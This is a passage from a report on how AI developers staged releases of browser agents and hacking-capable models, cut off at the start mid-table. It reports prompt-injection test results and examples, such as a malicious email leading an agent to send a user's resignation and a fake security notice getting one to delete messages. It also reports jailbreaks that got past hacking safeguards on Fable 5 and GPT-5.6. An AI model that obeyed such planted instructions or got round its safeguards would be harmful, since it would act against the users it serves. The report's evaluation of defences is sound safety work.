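| Ignored irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Protected data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resisted attacks that told it to fetch private data | 58% | 75% | 67% |
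| Asked for confirmation when it should have | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

ChatGPT agent did better than the first Operator on all three injection tests, but worse than the o3 version of Operator on both kinds of data theft. It failed a third of the tests in which an attacker told it to fetch private data, while o3 Operator had failed a quarter. Subscribers to cheaper plans therefore got an agent that resisted injection better than the one Pro subscribers had bought in January, but in some ways less well than the o3 version that had since replaced it.

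These tests covered only the model. The finished product also had monitors, watch mode and confirmations, and in OpenAI's tests it always asked before completing a financial transaction. OpenAI knew a successful attack could do more harm than before because the agent had more tools at once, so at launch the company switched off ChatGPT's memory, which an attacker might have tried to steal, and restricted what the terminal could fetch from the internet.

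OpenAI wrote that it had expanded on the controls from Operator's preview, but it did not name anything that Pro subscribers had found. It built the three tests of the visual browser from scenarios that red teamers had identified. Several outside cybersecurity organisations also attacked the agent before the launch. OpenAI withheld the details of their attacks and its fixes to avoid helping future attackers. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot tell which findings led to which fixes.

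### The attacks that testers had missed

In October 2025 OpenAI put a browser agent into ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser for Mac. This time it opened the agent to Plus, Pro and Business customers on the first day and warned that it might make mistakes on complex tasks. Users could choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent started work without access to their accounts on other sites (OpenAI).

Two months later OpenAI reported a new class of successful attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to invent them. The model proposed an injection, and a simulator showed it how the browser agent would respond, including the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from the public. The model then revised the injection and tried again. Through *reinforcement learning*, training that rewards success, it learned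 to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps.

Some of the attack strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in reports from outsiders. In one demonstration, a user asked for an automatic out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks it had found, strengthened other safeguards and gave the update to all Atlas users.

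This finding led to a real change, but it came from an internal test that did not need any subscribers. Subscribers on the cheaper Plus tier had already been using the agent for about two months, so OpenAI's earlier testing had not made it safe against these attacks before they got access. OpenAI hoped to find attacks before criminals did, and wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

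Outsiders still found attacks that mattered. OpenAI describes one that security researchers reported in 2025. It worked half the time in a test where the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails, a request an ordinary office worker might make.

### Claude for Chrome's first thousand users

Anthropic published more evidence than OpenAI about how its agent changed between access stages. On 26 August 2025, it began piloting Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, with 1,000 subscribers to its premium Max plan, admitted from a waitlist. Unlike Operator, which ran in its own browser, the extension worked in the user's browser, where people are often already signed in to their accounts.

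Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* gives safety as the reason for the limit. Anthropic wanted to see what people asked for, which websites they visited and what attacks looked like in practice, because its own tests could not reproduce all of that. It looked for users without sensitive or safety-critical setups. Before opening the agent more widely, it wanted to learn about more kinds of attack and bring their success rate "much closer to zero". It did not set a target figure, but others could use the attack success rate to judge the next stage.

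Anthropic ran 123 red-teaming test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email posing as a security notice got the agent to delete the user's messages without asking. With the safeguards, the rate fell to 11.2 per cent. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as invisible form fields, it fell from 35.7 per cent to zero.

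Willison (2025) called 11.2 per cent "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such a tool without complete protection. Anthropic had measured the rate in an autonomous mode that it did not recommend, and by default the agent asked before taking risky actions. The rate also covers only deliberate attacks, so it isn't the chance that an ordinary task goes wrong. But Willison's objection holds for anyone who is attacked, because losing control of an email account one time in nine would be intolerable.

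Anthropic made these improvements before it admitted the first 1,000 subscribers, but it then expanded access less cautiously than it had originally planned. Its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* record that access grew to 10,000 Max subscribers on 16 September, three weeks into the pilot, and to the rest of the Max waitlist on 29 September. The notes for those dates list new abilities, such as working in several tabs at once and continuing while the user looks at another tab, but no new results on attacks.

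On 24 November Anthropic opened the agent to all Max subscribers and published new test results. The tests used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts at each test environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded among those the model encountered.

| Model | No extra safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
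| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards had roughly halved the attack success rate in August, but in this test they cut it by about a fifth for the two Sonnet models and by less than a tenth for the others. The two tests measured somewhat different things, but the August test may have overstated how well the safeguards worked against an attacker who could keep trying.

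The results also cast doubt on the September expansion. When Anthropic admitted the rest of the waitlist, it made Sonnet 4.5 the agent's default model and called the model an improvement for browser tasks. With the old safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 was no harder to attack than Sonnet 4. Anthropic may have strengthened the safeguards by then, but it published nothing at the time to show that risk had fallen.

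The evidence for the November expansion is much better, because Anthropic connected a measured result to the wider release. It wrote that the improvements had informed its decision to open the agent to all Max subscribers. It attributed the improvements to reinforcement learning on simulated web pages, better classifiers to detect attacks, and expert human red teamers. It did not describe any attack that the pilot's users had encountered.

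Anthropic extended access to subscribers on its cheaper Pro plan and to Team and Enterprise customers on 18 December. By its own measure, the success rate of a known attack had fallen from 10.7 per cent in August to 2.0 per cent. If an attacker sent the same email to 10,000 people whose agents all read it, the attack would succeed against 200 of them at the new rate, compared with 1,070 at the old one. Anthropic acknowledged that even a 1 per cent rate was a meaningful risk.

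### The harder test of 2026

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, reports results on a new test with better attacks, which came from professional red teamers. The strongest safeguards available in November 2025 barely helped. With them, 16.7 per cent of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 17.6 per cent without them.

The same model had scored 1.4 per cent in the earlier test. That figure was accurate for the attacks Anthropic knew how to automate, but a skilled person could do far better. When Pro subscribers got access in December, their agent was much safer against familiar attacks, but a capable attacker could probably still have beaten it about one time in six. Anthropic could not measure this precisely until it had the harder test.

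Newer models and safeguards did much better on that test. Without the safeguards, Opus 5 let 3.8 per cent of attacks through. With detectors that scanned web content and a classifier that checked each action against the user's request, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5. The rate for Fable 5 was 0.3 per cent, and Anthropic manually reviewed the successful attacks and found that all had low severity.

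The risk had therefore fallen a great deal by general availability, at least from attacks that professional red teamers knew, though even a score of zero can't rule out rare failures. But most of the people Anthropic included in this last stage already had access, because the beta had been open to subscribers on every paid plan for about eight months. General availability mainly changed the product's status and gave the agent more freedom.

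Anthropic trains its models on a growing library of attacks collected from automated attackers, outside red teamers and "real-world monitoring". The attacks found through monitoring could include some on people who used the paid preview. This is the best sign that the preview contributed to the later improvements, but Anthropic did not say how many attacks came from the preview or whether any were new.

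OpenAI's newest published results are less encouraging. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacked directly in a chat, but failed more often when the attack came through tools or outside content. Browser agents get most of their information through those channels. OpenAI closed Atlas that month and moved its browser agent into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* says the company was building on lessons from Atlas, but the improvements it lists concern tabs, downloads, navigation and logging in.

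### Google's safeguards and Perplexity's free release

Google had begun even more narrowly, giving Project Mariner to trusted testers in December 2024, as it had with Bard. It opened the agent to American subscribers to AI Ultra in May 2025. Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* calls the agent a research prototype and invites feedback, but contains no safety measurements. Google also advertised Mariner as a benefit of AI Ultra, able to manage up to ten tasks at once, so the paid preview helped to sell subscriptions as well as collect feedback.

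Early users found Mariner slow and tiresome to supervise. TestingCatalog reported that it often asked for permission and needed a fair amount of oversight even for a simple Google search. These complaints matter for safety as well as convenience, because a safeguard can fail if it interrupts people so often that they stop reading what they approve.

Google discontinued Mariner in May 2026, but by then it had a browser agent in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the Chrome agent's safeguards seven weeks before its launch. One safeguard is a second model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly. Another safeguard limits the agent to websites relevant to the task. This would make it harder for an attack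 planted on a shopping site to reach the user's email, even if it manipulated the main model.

These protections have an advantage over training a model to recognise attacks, because they can limit the damage from an attack that nobody has seen before. But they depend on correctly judging which actions and sites a task requires. Parker acknowledged that this was hard to get right without seeing how users' tasks interacted with the limits, and Google started with a simpler version that it planned to adjust. That is a good reason to begin with a small group, since the limits can be too strict for the agent to be useful or too loose to protect users.

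Google launched the agent, auto browse, on 28 January 2026 for US subscribers to AI Ultra and the cheaper AI Pro plan, with a daily limit on use, as 9to5Google (2026) reported. Google had tested auto browse beforehand, but PPC Land noted that Google's announcement gave neither the number of testers nor any measured results. Parker had described automated red teaming without giving success rates. Auto browse's safeguards may well have been better than Mariner's, but outsiders can't tell how much the risk had fallen.

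By August 2026 Google still had not opened auto browse to everyone. In *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android*, Dsilva (2026) announced that all Android users in the United States could use Chrome's assistant to summarise pages and answer questions, but only AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers could let it act for them. Requiring payment for the riskier ability could be a safety measure or only a way to limit computing costs, and the announcement gives no reason for it.

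Perplexity, an AI search company, moved fastest, releasing its browser, Comet, to top-tier subscribers in July 2025 and making it free to everyone in October. In between, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported that Comet was prone to prompt injection, according to Beebom's *Anthropic Launches Claude AI Agent for Chrome*. Brave had a commercial interest in the result, but OpenAI and Anthropic had found the same kind of weakness in their own agents.

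During Comet's paid stage, outsiders found a specific safety problem, and Perplexity had a few weeks to respond before the free release. Brave's report shows that an attack was possible but doesn't measure how often one would succeed, so it can't serve as a baseline for judging whether Comet was safer by October.

### Why ordinary subscribers rarely find attacks

Bing's early users exposed its worst fault by talking to it for a long time. Ordinary use of a browser agent doesn't create a prompt injection, though, because somebody else has to plant the instructions. Criminals have little reason to write attacks for an agent that only 1,000 people use. If an attack works, the victim may not notice, since the instructions can be invisible and the agent may carry on with the original task. A pilot with no reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

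Few users attack their own agents the way the tester who paid $200 for Operator did. Google tried to attract more people like that by offering up to $20,000 for reports of serious weaknesses in Chrome's agent. Such a reward can reach experts a company would not have picked, and it doesn't depend on criminals attacking the agent during the preview.

Subscribers are well placed to notice an agent's mistakes because they know what they asked for and see what they get. The previews could therefore have added a great deal to OpenAI's early test of Operator, which found 13 errors in 100 tasks. But when OpenAI discussed mistakes by ChatGPT agent, it reported how often the agent asked for confirmation and gave no new error rate.

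Users also want an agent that interrupts them less. In February 2026 OpenAI made the agent in Atlas more persistent at long, tedious tasks (release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*). Anthropic began letting people approve a whole plan at once in November 2025, on the day it opened its agent to all Max subscribers. By August 2026 its agent could itself approve actions it judged safe, but it still asked before making a purchase or sharing personal data (Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*).

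Giving an agent more freedom can offset some of the safety gained from better defences. If each attack is a tenth as likely to succeed but the agent reads ten times as many hostile pages, its user will suffer as many successful attacks as before. Anthropic has also relaxed one of the pilot's firmest limits. In August 2025 it blocked the agent from financial sites, but *Use Claude in Chrome safely* now says that the agent asks for permission before opening them. It also strongly advises people not to use the agent to manage their accounts or investments.

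## How do releases to vetted organisations differ from waitlists?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it did not release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding *vulnerabilities*, software flaws that an attacker can exploit. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers with no commitment to releasing them safely. Anthropic therefore gave the model first to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

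A waitlist and a programme like Glasswing both keep most people out, but for different purposes. A waitlist used for safety admits a sample of a system's future users. With Glasswing, Anthropic wanted its partners to repair their software before attackers got a comparable model, and to keep Mythos away from attackers in the meantime. It did not choose the partners to represent the public, or to study the model itself, as OpenAI's research partners had studied GPT-2.

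A waitlist succeeds if users find faults in the AI system and the developer corrects them, whereas vetted access for security work succeeds if the people admitted find and repair faults in other software. For vetted access, the number of faults repaired is a better measure than the number found, because an attacker can still use an unrepaired fault.

| Model | First users in 2026 | Public release | Change in safeguards before the public release |
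|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations from April | None; Mythos 5 replaced it | Does not apply |
| Claude Fable 5 | The public | 9 June; offline from 12 June; back on 1 July | A new filter before its return |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners on 9 June; offline from 12 June; back for some US organisations after 26 June | None | Does not apply |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers from 26 June | 9 July | Fixes for attacks that outside testers reported, though some may predate the preview |
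| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Vetted security workers from August | None | Does not apply |

### Who received Mythos Preview

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations took part, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Partners were to use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

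Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million per partner if divided equally among the first 50. After that, it charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. ABI Research's *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing*, which gives these terms, also names Anthropic's limited computing power as a reason for the restriction. The high price makes this plausible, since OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for its strongest model that June. Glasswing may therefore also have been a way to ration capacity. Immediate revenue was probably not the main aim, since Anthropic was giving away much of the early use, but the programme did introduce many of the world's largest technology companies to its best model.

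On 2 June Anthropic announced it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing organisations by how much damage an attack on them would do makes sense for defence, but it would produce a poor sample of ordinary users.

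### Flaws found and flaws fixed

After about a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs much of the infrastructure behind websites, had found 400 of them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier using an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

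It published much more detail about *open-source* projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 of them itself. The table shows the results for high-severity and critical flaws as of 22 May.

| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high-severity or critical | 1,094 |
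| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic sent 175 of the 530 reports without checking them first, because some maintainers had asked it to. Maintainers had fixed about one in seven of the reported flaws. If Mythos Preview's remaining estimates proved as accurate as those reviewers had checked, the projects contained nearly 3,900 such flaws, and maintainers had fixed about 2 per cent of them.

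Anthropic had reasonable explanations. Software developers usually have 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes it, and most of that time remained. Anthropic may also have missed some repairs that maintainers made without a public notice. The more basic problem, which Anthropic acknowledged, was that maintainers, many of them volunteers, could not keep up. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Giving more people the model would not have solved this, because repairing flaws was now harder than finding them.

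In another programme, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model already on sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to the companies repairing their own code. It did not say how severe the flaws were, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 75. Still, the result suggests that a developer should consider who can make repairs, as well as who can be trusted, when choosing who gets access.

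The open-source figures are also weak evidence of whether vetted access worked, since Anthropic could have scanned public code without admitting any partners. Better evidence comes from Mozilla's 271 repairs and a release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, that contained over five times its usual number of patches. Anthropic sensibly withheld details of unrepaired flaws to avoid helping attackers. Publishing the total number of partners' repairs would have carried little such risk and would have provided the most useful measure of the programme.

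### What had to be true before a general release

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to keep people from misusing such a model. It planned a general release once it had developed "far stronger safeguards". On 2 June it repeated that nobody had yet developed them. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart to Fable 5, went to vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5's classifiers check for requests related to hacking, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the system sends these requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

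During the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of forbidden requests. The 2 June post was therefore probably either very cautious or already out of date. Anthropic had never said what test result would be good enough, so outsiders can't check whether Fable 5 met Anthropic's condition.

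The condition also concerned safeguards, not repairs. Fable 5 came out 63 days after Glasswing began, so a maintainer told of a flaw on the first day would still have had 27 of the usual 90 days left to fix it. Anthropic could reply that the public version lacked the dangerous abilities, so defenders kept their advantage, which is a good answer if the safeguards hold. Because the two versions differ, vetted access can also continue after the public release, whereas a waitlist has no purpose once everyone can use the same system.

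The Mythos Preview release does well on the three tests: Anthropic gave a specific safety reason on the first day, documented the dangerous ability, and gave the public a version with safeguards against it. But Anthropic knew about the danger before it admitted any partners. The partners confirmed how useful the model was and did some of the repairs, while the testers who attacked the safeguards contributed more directly to the wider release than the partners did.

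### OpenAI's trusted access for security work

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets individuals as well as organisations apply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), people who verify their identity can use its models for sensitive defensive work, such as analysing malicious software or confirming that a patch works. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous requests. Anthropic's similar Cyber Verification Program removes some safeguards on its public models for security professionals.

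In August 2026 OpenAI expanded Daybreak, the wider security programme that includes Trusted Access, and split it in two. Daybreak Blue offers general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer filters that normally block hacking requests. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports how often each version completed requests for offensive techniques, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

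| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous security model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing Sol's outer filters made almost no difference to these requests, presumably because OpenAI had trained the model itself to refuse them. The important decision is therefore whom to admit to Red, where the model completes about 63 times as many of these requests as ordinary Sol does. OpenAI requires identity checks and legal declarations, and restricts how the model is used. From September, every individual Daybreak account also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes an account harder to steal. These requirements screen applicants much better than a $200 subscription does, but they can't rule out a qualified person with bad intentions.

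Defenders may not always need the less restricted model, which is a good reason to keep Red small. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber was worse than plain Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them, and recommended Blue as the starting point for defensive work.

OpenAI's published results have the same weakness as Anthropic's. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, and Google fixed them. OpenAI also reported more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, but disclosure of its other findings was still under way. OpenAI made these discoveries itself. SpecterOps, a security company in the programme, said the model had finished in under a day work that older models had left unresolved for weeks. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many flaws were fixed.

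### The June executive order

On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order setting up a voluntary government review of the most capable models. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", one whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so they can protect critical infrastructure.

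The order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence for AI models. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, reports that the White House cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30 after concerns that the original order could hurt American competitiveness.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports generally described them as a review before public release. If a developer used all 30 days and then gave the partners a month of exclusive access, the public would wait two months.

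The administration said it wanted to strengthen government and private computer systems without holding back the industry. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that officials had grown more worried since Anthropic warned that criminals could use Mythos against critical networks. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had alarmed everyone in Washington, but conceded that the warning had some truth to it.

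### Why Fable 5 went offline after three days

On 12 June the government imposed mandatory export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring access by all foreign nationals, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter did not explain the security concern. The company understood the concern to be about a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities in a program and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

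Anthropic acknowledged the bypass but disputed its importance. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic described the task as routine defensive work that its filters blocked only as a precaution. It believed the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

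Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but independent experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models already posed. He said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the government's action had a factual basis. About 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that the ban deprived defenders of the best models without removing any real danger.

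The government had some reason for caution, because a bypass that works on one harmless task might also work on a dangerous one, and finding out takes time. But that would justify an urgent investigation more easily than withdrawing the product from everybody. Asking Anthropic to block the technique while Fable 5 stayed online would probably have dealt with the reported problem and caused much less disruption.

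On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic did change a safeguard in between, training a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but wrongly blocked ordinary programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. These promises may matter more than the classifier, since they gave the administration much of what its voluntary review was supposed to provide.

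Measured against the three tests, the suspension involved a specific finding that clearly led to a new safeguard. Its safety value was small, however, if the bypass gave attackers nothing new, as Anthropic and Stamos argued. Amazon's researchers had reported the problem before the restriction began, so it was not discovered by vetted users during restricted access.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

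OpenAI was then preparing GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model. Lutnick reportedly called Altman to warn him not to release it publicly without prior approval, according to Techopedia. On 26 June OpenAI opened Sol and two smaller versions to about 20 customers whose names it had shared with the government. The Next Web (2026) called this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

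OpenAI said it was limiting access at the government's request. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it objected that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people who defend computer systems. It had agreed because it considered this the best route to a wider release within weeks. OpenAI also gave its own safety reason for releasing Sol in phases. Sol had not carried out a complete attack on Chrome or Firefox by itself in tests, but OpenAI could not foresee every way people might combine it with other tools.

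OpenAI wanted the preview to test whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. Twenty approved organisations could provide some evidence of this, but they were a very small and unusual sample and were unlikely to show how criminals would attack the safeguards.

The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days later. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had changed the models before release, and the company did not answer its questions. OpenAI's July system card listed among its main points that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published in June, did not list this among its main points. OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards during the preview, or it may have chosen to emphasise work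 it had already done.

The evidence about outside testers is better. Four private organisations began attacking the safeguards on 3 June and continued for more than a month, so part of their work overlapped with the preview. OpenAI says that before the launch it dealt with everything they found. Its own automated search had also found a universal jailbreak that let the model solve 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and further safeguards reduced that to zero.

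Britain's AISI got less reassuring results, finding universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours. However, it could see more of how the safeguards worked than a real attacker could. OpenAI worked to block the methods AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

This makes the treatment of Fable 5 harder to defend. The US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model over a narrow bypass, then accepted the release of GPT-5.6 although British government testers had repeatedly found broad bypasses. The models were not equally dangerous, since Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at hacking than any other model, which might justify a stricter standard. But if officials applied one, neither company explained what it was in its account of the decisions.

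Sol's preview had a stated security reason, and OpenAI recorded safety findings around the same time, but it credited them to testers rather than to the 20 customers. The 13-day preview was also too short to give defenders much of a head start, since open-source repairs in Glasswing took an average of about 14 days per patch.

A release to hand-picked users isn't necessarily part of a security programme. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was also open only to selected users. Without evidence of why Google restricted access, or of what those users found or fixed, Carbon can't be classed as either a successful safety stage or rationing.

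### Who counts as a trusted partner?

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI systems find. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* summarises a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the partners they admitted to Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official replied that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies took part voluntarily. This is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement about approving Fable 5. A company that had just seen Anthropic lose its main product for more than two weeks also might not feel free to refuse.

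The administration finished its review framework by early August but decided not to publish it. Officials went through it with selected companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the 30-day review, developers would have to restrict their own employees' access, store the model in a highly secure environment and log everyone who used it.

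Axios could not establish which trusted partners would get early access, or whether foreign governments could qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported confusion about the programme outside the administration and said membership could be one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America". Businesses on the list could benefit greatly from getting the best models before their competitors.

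The uncertainty also makes favouritism possible. Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told PBS that the order was a step in the right direction but gave the NSA's director too much discretion. Londoño feared that the government could use that discretion against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic.

Keeping the hacking tests secret is defensible, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do well on them. The rules for becoming a trusted partner don't need the same secrecy. The executive order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A small hospital can hardly prepare an application without knowing the entry requirements, while a large technology company can ask the White House directly.

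The framework also leaves out models with published weights, which limits how long vetted access can keep a capability from attackers. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights became public in July, matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test, though that doesn't show it was as good at hacking. Sacks used its launch to argue that the United States would lose the AI race if it restricted itself with rules that other countries ignored. The prospect of downloadable models as capable as Mythos is also a reason for defenders to repair software faster, because the American government can restrict Anthropic's customers but not everyone who downloads a Chinese model.

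## Has an early stage ever held back a wider release?

Anthropic never released Claude Mythos Preview to the public, but it announced that decision on the day its partner programme began. Most other access stages ended in a wider release. A few months of limited access is weak evidence of caution if the developer means to release the system whatever happens. Systems that a developer cancelled, or kept restricted for longer than planned, are better evidence. Even then, the developer may have acted on a worry it already had rather than on anything early users found.

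OpenAI provides four cases.

| System | What OpenAI held back | What it acted on | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine, 2024 | Copying voices from recordings | Outside advice about a known danger | Still limited to eligible customers in 2026 |
| Deep research, 2025 | Access through the API | Unclear, because OpenAI withdrew its first explanation | Opened in June 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | The whole model for several weeks, then its strongest hacking abilities | OpenAI's own tests | Released on 3 September |
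| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | The whole model | OpenAI's own tests | Cancelled |

### Voice Engine's long preview

Voice Engine can copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI built it in late 2022 and at first used it only with voices the company had chosen. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model powered ChatGPT's voices from September 2023 and six preset voices in the API from that November, all based on professional actors. In late 2023, a small group of partners began privately testing its ability to copy other people's voices.

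OpenAI had planned to open Voice Engine on 7 March 2024 to 100 developers whose apps had a social benefit or used the technology responsibly, and had already set prices, according to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025). Instead, it announced the tool three weeks later without a way to sign up, and only about ten developers had access. A spokesperson told The Japan Times (2024) that OpenAI had scaled back the release after feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers.

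Concern about voice copying predated the preview. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of voters in New Hampshire had just received automated calls imitating President Biden's voice, and that several start-ups already sold voice-copying tools. A commentator for GZERO Media argued that nobody needed a limited test to understand the risks. OpenAI had been discussing them with policymakers since the summer of 2023.

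Most of what OpenAI reported learning from its partners concerned the tool's usefulness. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes doctors who restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had made for a school project. Another partner used the tool to coach community health workers in Swahili and Sheng. A year later, the head of Livox, which makes communication software for people with disabilities, called the voices impressive but could not put them in a product because many Livox customers lack a steady internet connection (All Global News' *OpenAI Voice Cloning Tool*).

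OpenAI published no case of misuse or of a failed safeguard from the preview, but the preview's terms made it unlikely that either would be found. Partners needed the speaker's consent, had to tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and could not let individual users create their own voices. Ten companies working under those rules could show useful applications of the tool but reveal little about how a fraudster would use it.

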